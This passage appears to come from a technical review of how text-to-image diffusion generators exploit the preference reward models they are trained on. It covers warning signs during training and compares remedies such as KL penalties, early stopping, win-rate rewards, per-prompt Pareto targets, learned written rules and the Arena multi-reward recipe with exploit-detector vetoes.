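They also report a joint collapse rate, the share of images that are worse than the baseline on every score. If this includes the trained score, it can miss typical reward hacking, because a hacked image scores higher than the baseline on the trained score. The collapse rate is more useful when it covers only scores not used in training.

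A developer can check for these signs during training:

- The trained score keeps rising while independent scores stall or fall. PickScore and HPS v2 share a CLIP backbone, so the checks should also include an object detector or a vision-language model that played no part in training.
- Colours, faces and layouts become more alike. This is easiest to see in a grid of images from many prompts and several starting noises, next to the base model's images for the same prompts and noises.
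- Details of the prompt disappear. Useful test prompts ask for something the score tends to undervalue, such as a simple line drawing or a black-and-white photograph, or for an exact number of objects.
- Deformed or duplicated parts persist or become more common, even as the score improves. People should inspect hands, tools and the places where objects meet at full size, since HPS v2 could not tell clean images from deformed ones.
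- People stop preferring the new images in blind comparisons with the base model or an earlier checkpoint. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall in the win rate from 60% to 50% would be clear, but a fall from 60% to 57% would not.

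## Limiting exploitation of the score

The simplest remedies keep the preference score unchanged and limit how far training can optimize a generator for it. Others change how training uses the score, or add checks for what the score misses.

### Penalising distance from the base model

A KL penalty makes it costly for the generator to move away from the base model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(trained generator ‖ base model)

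where β sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* gives the generator that would maximise this exactly:

probability of an image = base model's probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model makes an image that exploits the score once in a million tries, and this image scores 2 points higher than all the others. With β = 0.5, the trained generator would make it about once in 18,000 tries. With β = 0.1, the generator would make it almost 500 times as often as all the other images combined.

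Under this formula, the penalty holds back a rare, excellent image as much as a rare exploit with the same score. *GARDO* adds that the penalty grows as the generator moves away from the base model, until it can outweigh the reward and slow learning. In a small test on artificial data, a large β kept the reward from rising, while a small β made the outputs collapse onto a few types.

In practice, a mild penalty lowers final scores only slightly, if at all. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. The average PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, a gain about a tenth smaller. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a smaller FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once. A penalty with β = 0.001 reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPS v2 without lowering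 any of the final scores.

But mild penalties do not reliably prevent exploitation. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists a β of 0.01 for its training runs, and its generator still learned to exploit HPSv3. Ban and colleagues used 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev, which still became steadily worse at following prompts when they trained it on a preference score alone. (These values are not directly comparable, because the training programs scale their rewards differently.)

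*GARDO* applies the penalty only where the score looks untrustworthy. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scores, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training score but only 40% and 50% on the others, the difference is 0.50, which is a warning sign. Penalising only the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences was enough to prevent reward hacking in its experiments. However, an exploit that also raises the other two scores would escape the penalty. The method also periodically replaces the base model in the formula with a recent copy of the generator, which speeds up learning but removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can drift.

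### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the images get worse. The only extra work is checking image quality to find the right moment, and they can't rely on the training score for this because it keeps rising. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2, image quality began to collapse around step 160 with no drop in the score.

Ba and colleagues tested whether simple statistics of the reward scores could detect exploitation. They trained a generator on several reward models and made 50 images for one prompt at each checkpoint. Experts judged that exploitation of HPS began at step 200. The averages and standard deviations of the scores showed no clear change there. The KL divergence of the scores from a reference distribution jumped, but it did so for all four reward models and so could not identify which one was being exploited. The average HPS score for this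 prompt also fell after step 100, although reward hacking should have raised it. This fall makes the experts' judgment less certain, and Ba and colleagues do not explain it.

Early stopping also does not help if a run never improves on the base model. Ban and colleagues checked FLUX.2-dev every 30 training steps. With PickScore as the only reward, the generator already lost to the base model at the first check. With the Arena reward model, even the best checkpoint did not clearly improve on the base model.

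### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang and colleagues want to remove the "illusory advantage" that arises when images in a group have nearly equal scores and training divides each score's difference from the group mean by a tiny standard deviation. Suppose HPS v2 gives four images of a castle scores of 28.00, 28.01, 28.02 and 28.05, after multiplying by 100. The standard deviation is only 0.019, so the last image's lead of 0.03 over the mean becomes an advantage of about 1.6.

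Now suppose the second image has a slightly more saturated sky, and HPS v2 has a small bias that adds 0.04 to its score for this. The image's advantage changes from −0.53 to +0.94, so training makes such skies more likely instead of less.

Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, uses comparisons instead of scores. A vision-language model, the reasoning version of UnifiedReward, compares every pair of images in the group. The reward for each image is its win rate within the group:

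win rate = number of images it beats / (group size − 1)

The program then calculates advantages from the win rates in the usual way. Wang and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev and also tried an intermediate version that converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how faithfully images follow their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
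|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| HPS v2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward score as win rate | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Training on HPS v2 made the images oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward scores made them unnaturally dark. Converting the same UnifiedReward scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening. On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO beats training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.8 points. The conversion to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of those points, and most of the gain seems to come from using a better judge.

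The explanation based on tiny differences is also incomplete, because win rates exaggerate them too. If a judge ranks four nearly identical images without ties, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for four images of very different quality.

Win rates limit the effect of one extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 from raw scores. If the judge ranks all eight images, the top one gets 1.53 from win rates, however far ahead it is. An exploit with an unusually high score then doesn't cause an unusually large update, which may be why training was more stable. But if the judge consistently prefers dark images, training would still push the generator towards them.

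Pref-GRPO is practical for small groups. With eight images per group, calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per step, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Pref-GRPO also tolerates some errors in the comparisons, since randomly reversing 10% of them lowered its UniGenBench result only from 69.5 to 67.9. But these are all automatic measurements. The Gemini model that graded UniGenBench matched the majority view of the people who checked it 83% of the time, but Wang and colleagues report no human comparisons of the trained generators.

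### Setting a target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues published a method called Pareto-guided optimal transport in May 2026. They attribute reward hacking partly to ordinary training, which uses the same target for all prompts, and partly to reward models that predict people's choices poorly. Their method gives each prompt its own target.

Before training, the base model makes 50 images for each prompt, and several reward models score them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. If three images score (7, 4), (5, 6) and (4, 3) on two reward models, the first two form the frontier, because both dominate the third and each beats the other on one score.

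During training, the program finds new images whose scores fall short of the frontier. Optimal transport matches these scores to points on the frontier so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Training then reduces this distance by sending the gradient back through the reward models.

With a single score, this loss would be

(target − score)²

The loss gradient shrinks as the score approaches the target and disappears when they are equal, whereas ordinary training has no such stopping point. The targets also come from images that the base model made, so the generator can reach them without producing outlandish images. In effect, it learns to routinely match its earlier best attempts out of 50.

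A second safeguard removes weak reward models during training. Ba and colleagues collected images spoiled by optimising each of their four reward models. Optimising HPS, for instance, produced oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, while optimising CLIP produced pixelated textures. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared new images with these examples. If it found early signs of damage, the program dropped the reward model responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint. It dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. In a separate test on 200 images, GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

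Ten annotators compared images generated from 300 user prompts. They preferred the new method's images to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76.3% of comparisons. The figure was 79.6% against a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four scores, but only 61.3% against one trained on HP alone. Choosing a good reward model therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, even without using frontiers or optimal transport.

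The method's protection is also limited. After step 800, the program replaces the fixed frontier with the best images from the current generator. The target can then keep rising, and the method's safety depends on HP and ICT being hard to exploit. Ba and colleagues classify these two models as strong because they predicted people's choices about 88% of the time, but both models and part of the test data come from the group's own earlier work. GPT-4o also needs examples of the damage each reward model causes, so developers have to exploit every reward model once before they can guard against that damage.

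### Learning written rules

A preference score does not reveal why an image scored well. *AutoRubric-T2I* replaces it with a list of weighted rules in plain English. A vision-language model examines 256 preference pairs, explains why people preferred one image in each, and turns the explanations into general rules. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks images against every rule. The score for an image is

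score = Σ wⱼ × probability of "yes" for rule j

where wⱼ is the weight of the rule. The program chooses the weights by logistic regression on the differences in scores between the two images in each pair. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with up to 20 rules in place of millions of trained parameters. A penalty on the weights removes rules that add little. The program then finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, has the vision-language model write new rules to cover them, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

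One prompt asked for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The learned rules are meant to catch this kind of failure. Under them, the image scored well on visual quality but poorly on prompt details and structure. A generator trained on the rules instead of HPSv3 drew the hat and snowball in the right arrangement.

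The rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With rules learned from HPSv3's data, the generator scored 71.6% on TIIF's short prompts, compared with 68.8% with HPSv3 itself. The rules slightly raised the generator's score on UniGenBench++'s short prompts, to 62.7%, whereas HPSv3 lowered it.

Thirty graduate students each chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained with these rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error, about four points either way, assumes the 600 choices are independent. But every student saw the same 20 prompts, so the result could vary by more than that with different prompts.

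Written rules can still contain the biases of the data they are learned from. In one set learned from HPSv3's data, the heaviest rule, with a weight of 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. A rule about including every requested object has a weight of only 0.50. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when one image is much more attractive. A generator could exploit these rules just as it exploits a preference score, but developers can read such a rule and delete it.

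The main drawback is speed, since a vision-language model must run 20 checks on each image. The weights may also fit other kinds of prompt poorly, although refitting them requires only a few hundred pairs.

### The Arena recipe

The rules in *AutoRubric-T2I* are the same for every prompt, so a rule can require that an image contain the requested objects but cannot name those objects. Ban and colleagues write separate questions for each prompt and also keep the preference score. Their recipe, published in October 2026, has three stages and combines the following rewards.

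The preference reward is either PickScore or the Arena reward model. It measures general appeal.

The faithfulness reward is the share of yes answers on a checklist. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 user prompts into about 18 yes-or-no questions, which Qwen3.6-27B answers during training. For a round YouTube logo, the questions include whether the image is a logo and whether the logo is round. If the first answer is no, the second also counts as no, so the generator gets no credit for a round object that isn't a logo.

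A generator can satisfy such a checklist by adding unwanted content. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on the preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint reward discourages this with questions about unwanted content, such as whether the background is plain when the prompt specifies no background.

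The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, because extra details are welcome in pictures made from other prompts. Gemini classified each prompt as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

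The program rescales each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the batch, then adds them with equal weights. The first stage trains a generator on this sum.

For the second stage, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the first generator and found two recurring exploits:

- The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of meaningless letters on a napkin.
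- It drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. A picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow came out looking like a photograph, though the base model had drawn it correctly.

They wrote a detector for each. The text detector asks Qwen3.6-27B whether an image is free of garbled or needlessly repeated text. The style detector asks which of two images looks more photorealistic, the new one or the base model's image for the same prompt. It runs only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style, and it judges the pair in both orders. Hong and colleagues had added their artefact score to the other rewards, but here the detectors can only take reward away:

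adjusted preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the rescaled preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If an image with garbled text has a preference reward of +1.5, the veto reduces it to 0, but a reward of −0.8 would stay unchanged. Images without exploits get no bonus, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks.

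The third stage averages the weights that the first two stages added to the base model. This takes no further training.

### What each part contributes

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared the trained generators with the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the win rates for each preference reward, the Arena reward model and PickScore.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
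|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Stage 1: constraints added | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Stage 2: detectors added | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Stage 3: average of stages 1 and 2 | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Adding the faithfulness checklist produced the largest gain in three of the four columns. However, the checklist alone gave a win rate of only about 0.37 with either judge, because the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. The preference score is therefore still useful, even though training on it alone barely helped.

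The value of the later stages depends on the judge. With the Arena reward model, the win rate rose by another 7 points after the checklist when Gemini was the judge, but by only 1.5 points when GPT-5.4 was, which is within the margin of error.

Using more rewards does not guarantee a better result. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with the recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP score and adds object and text checks in some stages. The trained model's win rate with Gemini was 0.290, far below the win rate from training with a single preference score.

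How the rewards fit together mattered as well. These comparisons use Gemini as the judge.

| Change to the recipe | Arena | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| Constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Average of two checkpoints from one run | 0.644 | 0.561 |
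| Average of stages 1 and 2 | 0.660 | 0.626 |

Applying the constraints to every prompt removed harmless details and turned one background plain white. The large advantage of vetoes fits the idea that a reward for avoiding exploits becomes another target for optimization. But Ban and colleagues gave the added reward the same weight as each of the others and didn't test a smaller one, so it may have overwhelmed the other rewards, which would partly explain its poor result.

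Stage 2 did slightly worse than stage 1 with Gemini, so the detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they did change where the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins in stage 2, up from 3% in stage 1. The two generators also often failed on different prompts. Stage 1 clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and stage 2 on 234, but only 92 prompts were on both lists. This difference is probably why averaging their weights helped.

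### Human votes and the remaining risks

Ban and colleagues then entered the generators in the blind votes on Arena's public leaderboard.

| Generator | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, base model | 1132.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev, stage 1 | 1190.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev, stage 3 | 1202.1 |
| Ideogram 4, base model | 1204 |
| Ideogram 4, stage 1 | 1223.5 |

The published margins of error are 14 points for the FLUX.2-dev base model and 13 for stage 3, so the total gain of 69 points is well beyond chance. Stage 1 accounts for 57 of those points. The other 12, which came from adding the detectors and averaging the weights, are within the margins of error.

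Ideogram 4 improved by about 20 points with a modified recipe. Training had damaged its ability to write text in images, so Ban and colleagues added a reward for correct lettering. They also left out the other two stages because they saw no clear exploits after stage 1.

These are the best human results for any of the remedies, but they cover only two base models. Ban and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance. They picked the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts they used to report win rates, which makes those rates somewhat too high. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, stage 3 still won 60.1% of comparisons, but preference-only training won 52.7%, so the gap between them was about half as large as on the first 1,000 prompts.

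The detectors cover only the exploits that people noticed in one generator. If further training produced a new exploit, such as a particular face or colour scheme, neither detector would respond to it. Somebody would have to inspect the failures again and write another question.

The automatic judges may also share errors. Qwen3.6-27B answers the checklists and runs the detectors, and the Arena reward model was fine-tuned from it, so all three may miss the same malformed hand. Gemini models wrote the checklists, classified the prompts, expanded them before image generation and judged most of the comparisons. Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand. GPT-5.4, a partly independent check, found smaller gains with the Arena reward model.

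Human votes avoid these problems, but they are not fully independent of the training. The Arena reward model learned from votes on the same site, so images that match its users' shared tastes, such as for vivid colours or attractive faces, can raise both the preference score and the generator's Elo rating. A correction like the one proposed for facial attractiveness can remove a known preference from the score, but voters would still favour images that match it. Annotators recruited elsewhere and told to judge prompt faithfulness separately from visual appeal could show how much of the 69-point gain comes from following prompts better.
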